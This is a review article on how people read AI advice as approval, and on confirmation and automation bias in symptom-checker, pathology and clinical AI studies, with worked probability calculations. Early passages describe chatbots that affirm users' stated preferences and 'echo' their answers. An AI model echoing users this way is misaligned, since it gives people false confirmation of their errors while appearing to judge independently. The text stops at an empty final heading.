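# Reading AI Advice as Approval: Endorsement and Confirmation Bias in AI-Assisted Decisions

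## What it means to take AI advice as approval

Perceived endorsement is a user's belief that an AI system approves of a choice, whether or not its output expressed approval. It matters most when a person consults the system after the choice is made or half made, because they can then easily mistake an analysis for a second opinion. Psychologists have studied for decades how people use advice and how they treat evidence about things they already believe. Experiments with AI advisers borrow most of their methods and vocabulary from that work.

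Suppose a woman has two job offers and has decided to join the smaller company. She tells a chatbot her decision and asks it to analyse it. The reply lists five points in the company's favour: the pay, the commute, wider duties, a likely promotion, and a manager she got on with at the interview. She then tells a friend that the AI approves of her choice.

The chatbot listed five points in favour of the job she named, and each may be true. A reader can also take the list as agreement, since it has nothing on the other side. Approval would mean judging that job the better of the two, and the chatbot's answer does not compare them. She added that judgement herself. Whether it was justified depends on what the chatbot would have written if she had named the other company, which she did not check. If it would have given five points for that job as well, the five she got do not help her choose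 between the offers, though they may still be useful to know.

So "the AI agrees with me" can describe different situations that may look much the same on the screen. The system may compare the offers without knowing her preference and favour the same job, which gives her real evidence. It may favour that job because she stated her preference first, and chatbots affirm their users more often than other people would. Or the text may favour neither job, and she reads approval into it.

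### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the experiments, Nickerson (1998) stressed that people mostly do this without noticing. Unlike a lawyer who knowingly argues one side of a case, they believe they are weighing the evidence impartially. People also favour hypotheses in which they have no stake.

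The bias can enter the job decision at three points. When she searches for evidence, she asks only about the offer she has picked. When she interprets the evidence, she reads "wider duties" as room to grow, though the same words could describe an understaffed office. When she remembers the evidence, she may recall it as supporting her choice more than it did. Nickerson describes experiments by Deanna Kuhn in which people remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. He also cites work by Jonathan Baron, who found that many people rate one-sided arguments above two-sided ones. If the same is true of chatbot replies, she may think a reply with five points for the offer and none against is a better analysis than a balanced one.

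Much of this happens because people neglect the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An observation supports the hypothesis only so far as this ratio exceeds 1, and one with a ratio near 1 is not diagnostic. Nickerson reports evidence that people often consider only the first probability. The woman asks herself whether a good job would produce five favourable points, which it would, but not how probable the same five points would be for the worse job.

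Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, even against one's own correct judgement. It leads a person to give up her first choice when the machine recommends the other option, whereas confirmation bias leads her to keep it.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put the contrast into a formula. By Bayes' theorem, a person should multiply her prior odds (how likely she thought each answer beforehand) by two likelihood ratios, one for the facts of the case and one for the AI's output. The researchers let a bias distort each factor through an exponent:

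final odds = (facts of the case)^α × (AI output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

She reasons correctly when all three exponents equal 1. In confirmation bias, γ exceeds 1, so her prior belief counts for too much. Anchoring on the AI, which other researchers have studied as part of automation bias, means that β exceeds 1. Selective use of the facts distorts α.

The author's own arithmetic shows how the two biases differ. Suppose a person is 60% sure of her answer after considering the facts of the case (prior odds of 1.5), and an AI that is right 80% of the time (a ratio of 4) picks the other answer. With correct weighting, her chance of being right falls to 27%, and she should switch. With γ at 4, she puts the chance at 56% and keeps her answer. An expert who is 90% sure and faces the same disagreement should end at 69% and keep her answer, but with β at 2 she drops to 36% and abandons an answer that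 was probably right.

When the AI agrees, the two biases have almost the same effect. Correct weighting takes the first person from 60% to 86%, while the inflated γ takes her to 95% and the inflated β to 96%. Under either bias, she keeps her answer and is too sure of it. The biases are therefore easier to tell apart when the AI disagrees, but perceived endorsement mostly concerns cases where it agrees. A person can also make a mistake when neither exponent is distorted. Rastogi and colleagues assume that, given the decision, the person perceives the facts and the AI's output independently. If the chatbot has read her preference and writes to suit it, the true ratio for its output may be close to 1, so a person who enters 4 uses the wrong ratio even if she weights it correctly.

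### The two-decision experiment

What people say about an adviser poorly predicts what they do with its advice. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record, such as keeping a decision, changing it or handing it over. A person may trust a system and still overrule it. Overreliance is acting on wrong advice when the person's own judgement, or a check, would have done better.

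To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have chosen without the advice, so the standard experiment records two decisions. The participant makes an initial decision and rates her confidence in it, then sees the advice, makes a final decision and rates her confidence again. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) used this design with a simulated AI symptom checker. Participants read a description of a patient, picked one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, listened to a recorded recommendation, then picked and rated again.

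Many studies count how often the final decision matches the AI's but leave out the person's initial decision. This can greatly overstate the AI's influence, because it includes every case in which the person already agreed with the AI. Campagner and colleagues analysed four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI ran as high as 81%, but their influence index, which subtracts agreement before the advice from agreement after it, never exceeded 0.27.

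Where the answer is a number, researchers usually summarise reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who first estimates the distance between two cities at 800 km, is advised that it is 1,000 km and settles on 850 km has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a meta-analysis with an average weight of 0.39, which most researchers interpret as too little use of other people's knowledge. Individual weights tend to cluster, since people often keep their own figure, take the adviser's or split the difference. AI advice can get a similar weight to human advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the weight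 was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

When the advice equals the person's first estimate, the formula's denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. When the two are close, the weight is erratic. For example, a person who moves from 800 to 820 after advice of 810 scores 2. Researchers commonly cut such values back to 1, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also leaves out rounds in which the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart. This exclusion is sensible, but it removes the rounds in which the adviser came closest to agreeing. Campagner and colleagues consider the measure uninformative for choices between categories, such as two jobs or three diagnoses.

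The effect of agreement therefore has to be measured through confidence ratings, which show it clearly. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had 27 students estimate the distances between 60 pairs of European capitals, with advice that differed from each student's first estimate by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, the students kept their estimate in about 80% of cases, which the weight of advice measure treats as ignoring the advice. Yet their confidence rose most after this advice, and the gain shrank to nothing when the advice was about 35 to 40% away. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, found the same pattern. These were small samples of students answering trivia questions, but *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports the same effect in experiments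 that asked people for probability distributions instead of single guesses. Agreement from a good adviser barely changed their best guess or its accuracy, but significantly raised their confidence.

### When agreement should raise confidence

It can be reasonable to become more confident when an adviser agrees. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter, explains that if people do better than chance and judge independently, the more accurate ones will agree with each other more often, so agreement can stand in for accuracy when nobody has the answers. Both conditions matter. An adviser who tosses a coin will agree half the time whatever the truth is, and two people who judge separately but share a bias, perhaps from reading the same recruitment brochure, will agree on their errors too. Løhre and Halkjelsvik similarly note that averaging two numerical estimates helps much less if both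 err in the same direction.

We can calculate how large the rise in confidence should be, again using the author's own figures. Suppose that in a task with two options, the user is right 60% of the time and an independent adviser is right 80% of the time. Both are right in 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of cases and both are wrong in 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so they agree in 0.56 of cases. When they agree, the user is right 0.48/0.56, or about 86%, of the time, which gives her good reason to feel much surer than before.

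If the adviser always repeats the user's choice, its agreement leaves her chance of being right at 60%. If it echoes her half the time and judges independently the other half, its agreement raises that chance, but by less than a fully independent adviser's would. She is right and it agrees in 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.54 of cases, and it agrees in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.78 of cases overall. Her chance of being right when it agrees is therefore 0.54/0.78, or about 69%.

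| Adviser | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Chance that the user is right, given agreement | User errors confirmed per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 86% | 8 |
| Echoes half the time | 90% | 60% | 69% | 24 |
| Always echoes | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40 |

The last column counts false confirmations, cases in which the advice repeats the user's error and can strengthen it. Even the independent adviser produces some. An adviser that echoes the user half the time produces three times as many, and the user cannot tell from any single reply whether it is an echo.

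Objections fare better. The half-echoing adviser can only disagree on the occasions when it judges independently, so when it does disagree, the chance that the user was right falls to 27%, exactly as with the fully independent adviser. Readiness to agree makes an adviser's agreement cheap and leaves its disagreement at full value. (The calculation supposes that the adviser never objects for show.)

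A good track record does not protect the user either. The half-echoing adviser is right 70% of the time overall. A user who knows that figure but assumes the adviser is independent will calculate that she is 78% likely to be right when it agrees with her, when the true figure is 69%. Her arithmetic is sound, and she may have no particular wish to be told she is right, but she has mistaken an echo of her own answer for independent agreement.

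The students in the distance experiment were in this position. Schultze and colleagues told them that their adviser was a person picked at random from 100 earlier participants, who had ranked seventh for accuracy. In fact, a program computed the advice by raising or lowering the student's first estimate by a fixed percentage. A figure within 5% of the student's would have been good evidence if it had come from an independent expert, but this one was derived from the student's estimate and so was no evidence for it. The students could not have known this, and they grew more confident. Their reasoning seems sound given what they had been told.

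People make a similar mistake with several human advisers. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2008) found that participants were more accurate when they drew on independent opinions, but more confident when they drew on dependent ones, which agreed with each other. The 2009 journal version suggests that people undervalue independent opinions that seem to conflict, and place some confidence in a consensus that arises only because the opinions were not independent.

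This limits what we can conclude from a confidence rating. If participants move from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale after an AI agrees with them, the agreement clearly had an effect, but whether they moved too far depends on how accurate the adviser was and whether it judged independently. Many experimenters script the advice to match or contradict the participant's first answer, so it reflects no independent judgement whose accuracy could be assessed. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* also points out that people are typically overconfident before they receive advice, so even agreement from a good adviser can leave them further from a realistic view of their chances.

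The woman with the job offers has an advantage over the students because nobody misled her about the source of the agreement. She typed her preference into the request herself. She could open a new conversation, describe both jobs without saying which she prefers, and ask for a comparison. A reply in favour of the smaller company would then be some evidence for choosing it. It is hard to say how strong that evidence would be, since there is no known correct answer to check it against and she doesn't know how often the chatbot gets such comparisons right.

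## A symptom checker that agrees or disagrees

People who consult a symptom checker have often already guessed what illness they have. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues recreated this situation in their self-diagnosis experiment, where each participant committed to a diagnosis before a simulated AI agreed or disagreed with it.

The 81 participants each worked through eight cases, for a total of 648 trials. The researchers wrote the cases in everyday language from an artificially generated dataset that links diseases to symptoms. Each case offered three diagnoses: the disease the symptoms came from and two others the researchers thought plausible. For every diagnosis, they scripted two or three sentences of spoken advice in German that named it and tied it to the symptoms, for example by pointing out that the symptoms had begun straight after a large meal. The software played the advice for the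 diagnosis the participant had just chosen in four of the eight cases, and the advice for a different diagnosis in the other four.

A virtual coin toss decided in which cases the AI agreed, so its agreement was no evidence that a diagnosis was right. Participants learned in a debriefing that the researchers had set the recommendations in advance. Until then, they were in much the same position as the students who estimated distances between capitals and received advice based on their own estimates.

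Participants changed their diagnosis in 148 of the 324 trials in which the AI contradicted it (45.7%) and in 4 of the 324 in which the AI confirmed it (1.2%). The researchers estimate that the odds of a switch were 230 times higher after contradiction. Because only four switches followed confirmation, the size of this difference is uncertain (the plausible range is 61 to 865), but its direction is clear.

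Participants' confidence rose by 0.96 points on the seven-point scale when the AI agreed with them, from 4.46 to 5.42, and fell by only 0.09 when it contradicted them, from about 4.4 to 4.3. They took a mean of 6.0 seconds to make their final choice after the AI contradicted them and 2.7 seconds after it agreed. A few very long pauses, including one of 172 seconds, inflate these means. A statistical model less sensitive to such pauses gives 4.7 and 2.6 seconds.

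### Why the average fall proves little

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain the switching, since someone who simply defers to the AI will switch when it contradicts her and not when it agrees. But they argue that automation bias doesn't fully explain the confidence ratings. A person equally sensitive to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence from contradiction as she gains from confirmation, whereas their participants gained almost a full point when the AI agreed and lost almost nothing when it disagreed. They conclude that participants showed confirmation bias as well as deference.

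The problem with this argument is that the second rating refers to whichever diagnosis the participant ended up with. An even-handed person should lose confidence in her first diagnosis when the AI contradicts it, but if she then switches, her second rating is of her confidence in the new diagnosis.

In the same two-option task, suppose a user is right 60% of the time and an independent adviser is right 80% of the time. If the adviser agrees with her, she should be 86% sure of her answer. If the adviser disagrees, she should switch and be about 73% sure of the new answer. Her confidence rises by 26 points after agreement and 13 points after disagreement, even though she is unbiased. A small average fall in confidence after contradiction is therefore weak evidence of confirmation bias in an experiment where participants switched in nearly half of the contradiction trials.

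The decision times do not help much either, because careful, deferential and dismissive users would all take longer when the symptom checker contradicts them than when it agrees. After agreement, there is little left to decide. After contradiction, a careful user has to compare two diagnoses, a user who defers completely has to find a different answer on the screen, and a user who wants to dismiss the advice has to look for a reason.

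### Participants who kept their diagnosis

The small average also combines two opposite changes. In the 176 contradiction trials where participants kept their diagnosis, confidence fell by 0.36. In the 148 where they switched, they were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, by 0.24. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) similarly reports that, after a mismatch with the AI, people who switched to its suggestion lost less confidence than people who did not.

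The keepers are better evidence than the average, because both of their ratings concern the same diagnosis. What should a rational keeper do? Suppose that she is 70% sure of her answer and hears an independent adviser who is right 60% of the time. These are realistic values for a laboratory task. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, used Bayes' rule as the benchmark for people who were right about 70% of the time and had advisers who were right 60% or 80% of the time. By the author's own arithmetic for a task with two options:

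after agreement: (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 78%

after disagreement: (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

She gains about 8 points from agreement and loses about 9 from disagreement. Whatever the starting values, a rational person who keeps her answer loses a little more from disagreement than she would have gained from agreement, provided there are two options and the adviser is equally accurate whichever is right. This is because the same evidence moves a probability less the closer it is to certainty.

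The experiment had three options, which changes the calculation slightly. If the user's remaining doubt and the adviser's errors divide evenly between the other two answers, her 70% becomes 88% after agreement and 54% after disagreement, so the gain and the loss are nearly equal. Participants' ratings, however, rose by 0.96 of a point after agreement and fell by only 0.36 among those who kept their answer after disagreement. The limits of the scale don't explain this difference, because ratings started near 4.4 and had more room to fall than to rise.

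This looks much more like confirmation bias, but participants chose whether to keep their diagnoses, and the analysis compares only the trials in which they kept them with all the confirmation trials. This matters because each piece of advice came with a reason. Participants presumably kept their diagnoses more often when the reason for a different one sounded weak, and a weak reason should lower their confidence only slightly. The confirmation trials include both weak and strong reasons.

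A second calculation made for this report, again for two options, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a rational user is 65% sure of her first answer. Half of the time she finds the AI's reason strong and treats the advice as 80% accurate, and the other half she finds it weak and treats the advice as 55% accurate. When the AI contradicts her, she switches if its reason seems strong and keeps her answer if it seems weak.

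| | After agreement | After contradiction, answer kept | After contradiction, answer switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (points on the seven-point scale) | +0.96 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Rational user (percentage points) | +14 | −5 | +3 |

The proportions are almost the same, which shows that people without any confirmation bias could produce all three results. The match is not evidence that participants reasoned this way, because the author picked the values to fit and seven-point ratings are not percentages.

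Röthlingshöfer and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that every participant received both confirming and contradicting advice, so a few stubborn people cannot explain the difference. They also repeated the analysis using only trials in which participants kept their first diagnosis, and a gap of 1.08 points remained. Giving everyone both kinds of advice accounts for differences between people, but the same person can still find one reason strong and the next one weak. The repeated analysis still compares nearly all of the confirmation trials with only the half of the contradiction trials in which participants chose not to change their diagnosis. A better test would be to ask participants how convincing they found each reason, then compare confirmation and contradiction trials with the same ratings.

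Another gap in the design is that participants always heard advice before giving a second rating. Perhaps any short explanation of the symptoms makes people feel they understand the case better, whichever diagnosis it supports. A general lift of only 0.30 of a point would account for the asymmetry among keepers. Without that lift, agreement would have added 0.66 and contradiction would have subtracted the same amount.

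Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether to expect such a rise in confidence. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and classified the articles again. Their confidence rose in all conditions, although their agreement with the reference labels barely moved, from 47% to about 50%. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), by contrast, unanimous panels of AI advisers raised confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 of a point and divided panels lowered it by about 0.2, so AI advice does not always make people surer. But a user who hears both sides from a divided panel is in a different position from one whom a single adviser contradicts.

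### When people cannot change their answer

An experiment with human partners avoids both problems. In *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others' Opinion Strength*, Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020) asked participants whether houses were on the market for more or less than a stated price. Participants bet between 1 and 60 cents on each answer, winning the stake if right and losing it if wrong. They were paid for ten trials drawn at random. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw what they believed were the answer and bet of a partner they had just met. They could then change their own bet but not their answer. In a tenth of the trials, the partner's opinion stayed hidden. In the rest, an algorithm generated the partner's responses so that the partner agreed with the participant half the time.

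Because participants could not switch answers, the analysis included every disagreement, even those that would have changed a participant's mind. The 31 participants in the analysis raised their bets by 7.94 cents after agreement and cut them by 3.57 cents after disagreement. Bets did not change when the opinion was hidden, so seeing the question again did not by itself make people more confident. The researchers found the same pattern in an earlier pilot with 17 people.

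Participants responded to disagreement much less than a rational bettor would. They had no particular reason to think their partner was a better or worse judge of house prices than they were, and their partner's bets were, on average, about as large as their own. When two equally good and equally confident judges disagree, each should think they have about an even chance of being right, which gives them no reason to bet more than the minimum. The average first bet was about 33 cents, so participants should have cut it by about 30 cents, roughly nine times as much as they did. Some may have believed they were better judges than their partner, but they were right only 52% of the time.

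Participants also gave little weight to how sure an opposing partner was. When the partner agreed, participants tended to bet more in the end if the partner had bet more (a partial correlation of 0.26). When the partner disagreed, the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants remembered the partner's bets equally well in both cases, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Kappes and colleagues suspect that people dismiss an opposing opinion as wrong and then disregard how strongly it is held.

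This is better evidence of confirmation bias than the symptom-checker ratings, and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite it to support their interpretation. It is less clear whether the finding applies to their participants. Kappes and colleagues did not let people change their answers because confirmation bias tends to be stronger when people are committed. They mention an earlier experiment in which people could reverse their judgements and showed no such bias, although participants there saw the new evidence for themselves, which is harder to dismiss than another person's opinion. The symptom-checker study falls between the two because participants received an opinion but could change their diagnosis.

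Confidence can also make people committed to a decision. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) recorded people's brain activity after they had made a decision. The brains of people who were highly confident in their decision gave extra weight to confirming evidence and stopped processing disconfirming evidence. If symptom-checker users behave similarly, the AI's disagreement would have the least effect on those who were most confident in their diagnosis beforehand. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues do not report whether participants who kept their diagnosis began with higher ratings than those who switched.

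People's confidence in their own memories seems to follow the same pattern. In *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity*, participants gained more confidence when a confederate (someone playing a part for the experimenters) agreed with them than they lost when the confederate disagreed.

### How often agreement and disagreement move people

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison using written AI responses. In a preregistered experiment, 304 people in the United States judged factual claims and controversial opinions on a slider from 0 to 100%, read an AI response, and moved the slider again. An AI that agreed strengthened the participant's belief in 28.7% of all trials, an AI that disagreed weakened it in 9.0%, and participants changed sides to match the AI in 21.0%.

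The AI agreed with participants more often than it disagreed, so the threefold gap between the first two figures doesn't mean that agreement had three times the effect. The AI always gave the correct answer to the factual claims, and 63.3% of participants' first judgements on those were already right. For the opinions, the researchers fixed agreement at half. With equally many trials of each kind, the AI agreed in about 57% of trials overall. Agreement strengthened beliefs in about 51% of the trials where it occurred, while disagreement weakened them in about 21% of its trials and reversed them in about 48% (the author's own calculation). The last figure is close to the 45.7% of diagnoses that changed in the symptom-checker experiment.

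By this measure, people moved towards the AI more often when it disagreed with them than when it agreed. The measure doesn't show how far they moved, and on the factual claims, people who changed sides were always correcting a mistake. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people mostly ignore an AI that contradicts them. They often give in, and the confirmation bias, if there is one, lies in how little the AI's disagreement makes those who hold out doubt their view.

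Some participants also misread the AI's position. Wu and colleagues found that beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of trials, but away from the position participants *thought* it had taken in only 12.2%. The AI's responses were written to support or oppose a particular claim, so misreadings may be more common when a chatbot gives a neutral analysis.

### A human-like or machine-like voice

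Röthlingshöfer and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether a human-like voice would strengthen the effect of the AI's advice. Each participant heard four cases in an expressive female voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and four in a flat synthetic voice with a lowered pitch. The wording for each diagnosis was the same in both voices.

The voice made no detectable difference to switching, confidence or decision time. The confidence result is fairly informative, because the gap between confirming and contradicting advice was about one point with either voice, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between voices runs from −0.33 to 0.24. The switching result is barely informative, because there were so few switches after confirming advice that the interval includes large effects in either direction.

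Participants rated the expressive voice as more human-like, natural, warm, pleasant, intelligible and trustworthy, but they did not rely on it more. Competence was the only quality, apart from aspects of how they spoke, on which the voices did not clearly differ, and it may be what matters when people decide whether to accept a diagnosis. The researchers suggest that the content of the advice mattered more than its delivery. They add that listeners found both voices fairly artificial, so a real human voice might still have an effect.

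### What an unscored diagnosis leaves open

The participants were a narrow group. Sixteen joined at a live event in return for a slice of pizza, the rest came through the researchers' extended personal networks, and 85% were under 35. They judged invented patients, so their own health was not at stake. The researchers think people with real symptoms might cling harder to the diagnosis they hope for, or might trust what they feel over the symptom checker's advice. The researchers did not preregister the study.

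The larger gap for anyone worried about symptom checkers, though, is that the researchers didn't score any diagnosis as right or wrong, because they are not medical professionals and no clinician validated the cases. The 148 switches may include some in which the AI led people to drop a good diagnosis and others in which it led them to drop a bad one. It is also unclear how many of the 324 confirmations were false confirmations, which researchers have recorded among pathologists, or whether participants grew as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers.

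## Specialists whose errors the AI repeats

Specialists might be less likely to treat an AI's agreement as proof, since their training gives them more knowledge to check it against. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for false confirmation among pathologists in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Unlike the symptom-checker researchers, they had a reference answer for every case.

The 28 participants all worked routinely with tissue samples, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every estimate, and in each round half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a real detection model instead of scripting the advice. It was very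 accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on others.

Pathologists usually estimate the proportion of tumour cells in a sample by eye because counting them takes too long. Errors matter because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the proportion in a sample with too little tumour DNA, the test can miss a mutation.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and a pathologist first estimates 60%. She may have overestimated because the tumour cells are larger than the inflammatory cells around them and fill more of the image. The AI may also estimate 60% if it has missed many of the small cells. She then keeps her estimate, which is 20 percentage points too high, and her confidence rises from 3 to 4.

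Now suppose the AI's estimate is 42%. She settles halfway between the two figures, at 51%. This cuts her error to 11 points, but her confidence drops to 2.5, so she is less sure of the more accurate estimate.

In the first case, the AI's agreement took away her chance to correct the estimate and removed the doubt that might have made her count the cells. The AI did not cause her error, so a count of the judgements it changed would miss this harm.

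### What the two-step analysis measures

Rosbach and colleagues began with 216 AI-assisted estimates that were off by more than five points. In all of them, the pathologist's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate erred in the same direction. The researchers compared the gap between the AI's estimate and the first one with the gap between the AI's estimate and the final one, using a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for each participant's general tendency to end up above or below the AI.

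The coefficient was 0.61. For every extra 10 points between the AI and the first estimate, the final estimate was about 6 points further from the AI. (The paper's formula subtracts the two gaps in opposite orders, which would make the coefficient negative. The positive figure makes sense only if both gaps run in the same direction.)

A pathologist could produce this result even if she had no preference for advice close to her own view. Suppose she always moves 39% of the way to the AI's estimate. If the AI is 10 points away, she ends up 6.1 points from it, and if it is 40 points away, she ends up 24.4 points from it. The coefficient is 0.61 even though she treats near and distant advice alike, and it would be 1 if she ignored the AI completely.

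Rosbach and colleagues recognise that a fixed weight, or disregard for the AI, could explain the result. A supplementary analysis adds to the doubt because the pattern was not limited to errors. The coefficient was still 0.52 among final estimates within five points of the truth.

Next, they tested whether the weight changes with the distance between the AI's estimate and the first estimate. They modelled the final estimate as a combination of the two, using only cases where the first and final estimates were both more than five points out. They ran the model separately for cases where the AI's estimate was close to the first and wrong in the same direction, and for cases where it was further away.

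| | AI within 15 points, sharing the error | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the first estimate (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Weight on the AI's estimate (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The pathologists seem to have relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that this was confirmation bias, but the figures are too imprecise to establish it. The two AI weights differ by 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.18 (calculated for this report, treating the two sets of cases as independent). The weights for close advice are especially uncertain because, like the weight of advice, they become erratic when the AI's figure is near the first estimate.

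Case selection may also explain some of the difference. When the AI's estimate was far from the pathologist's first estimate, the AI was sometimes right. A pathologist who fully adopted its correct estimate got a correct answer, so the researchers left that case out. When the AI shared the pathologist's error, adopting its estimate led to a wrong answer, and the case stayed in. Excluding the correct answers would lower the apparent weight on distant advice even if pathologists treated all advice the same way.

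More worryingly, participants were surer than usual of these wrong answers. Their confidence averaged 3.87 on the 78 shared errors, compared with 3.64 across all AI-assisted estimates, including the correct ones. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the AI's agreement, because images on which people and software agree may simply look easier. Comparing these ratings with the first-round ratings for the same images would help separate the two explanations.

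### Why time pressure appeared to weaken the effect

The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, since hurried people tend to rely on what they already believe. Instead, the coefficient from the first step fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. They suggest that pathologists who are short of time may show automation bias rather than confirmation bias, accepting the AI's estimate whether or not it matches their own.

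A simpler explanation is that the pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure. If they gave its estimate a fixed weight in each condition, a coefficient of 0.65 means that they moved 35% of the way to it, and 0.56 means that they moved 44% of the way. The coefficient would fall this way even if they had no preference for agreement in either condition. The researchers did not repeat the second step with and without the countdown, so the experiment doesn't show that time pressure weakened confirmation bias.

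Time pressure did increase reliance on the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed all 560 AI-assisted estimates from the same experiment and found that the weight pathologists gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. They also counted how often a pathologist abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. These switches occurred in 38 cases, or about 7%, and were equally frequent with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it.

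The AI still helped overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of that improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time.

### Experienced specialists are harder to move

The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Relying less on the AI gives pathologists some protection against bad advice that contradicts them, but little against false confirmation. When the AI repeats a pathologist's error, she ends up with the same wrong estimate whether she adopts its figure or ignores it.

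In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) also found that people who claimed more expertise in mental health were more sceptical of AI recommendations that contradicted their own diagnosis. They gave written cases to mental-health professionals and to psychology students who knew how to assess patients and decide what care they needed. Participants made an initial diagnosis and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system, which they trusted and accepted more readily when it matched their diagnosis.

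Rosbach and colleagues describe the acceptance measure as a self-reported likelihood, so it doesn't show how many participants would have changed a diagnosis. Some difference in acceptance between matching and differing recommendations is also unavoidable, because a psychologist has to decide that her own diagnosis was wrong before she accepts a different one. *Just like I thought*, an earlier experiment with police officers, likewise found that they followed AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Explanations did not increase their trust.

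Interviews and think-aloud studies suggest that doctors do notice when an AI disagrees with them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), one clinician said that a matching recommendation "made me feel better about that decision", but the AI more often raised doubts by disagreeing. Clinicians who had largely settled on a treatment kept to it anyway. An emergency doctor in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) changed some decisions after seeing the AI's recommendations, but was not always sure the changes were right.

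A newer experiment recorded what specialists did when an AI disagreed with them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 ear images, then to diagnose them again three months later with an AI's predictions. The AI got the main diagnosis right on 95 images.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Adopted the AI's diagnosis after first differing from it |
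|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

The professors were the most accurate on their own and the least willing to defer to the AI, sometimes mistakenly. The AI was wrong on five images, so it was wrong in at most 15 of the professors' 76 disagreements with it. They rejected its diagnosis 26 times, so it was right in at least 11 of those cases (author's calculation). With the AI's help, the professors were less accurate than the senior residents, who had been much less accurate than them without it.

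With only three professors, one unusually stubborn person could account for much of this. Clinicians may also have changed some diagnoses simply because they were looking at the images again after three months. But the results don't suggest that specialists generally dismiss an AI that contradicts them. When their diagnoses differed from the AI's, the 13 clinicians switched to the AI's 79.2% of the time. Lay participants did so 45.7% of the time in the study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, where a symptom checker agreed or disagreed with them at random.

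Expertise doesn't seem to prevent people from becoming more confident after switching to a wrong answer either, though the evidence is thin. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports examiners' confidence when assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. When experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one with the AI, their average confidence rose from 3.10 to 5.10, while that of non-experts rose from 2.65 to 3.10. There were only 31 such changes in total, and neither rise was statistically significant.

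### How often agreement hides an error

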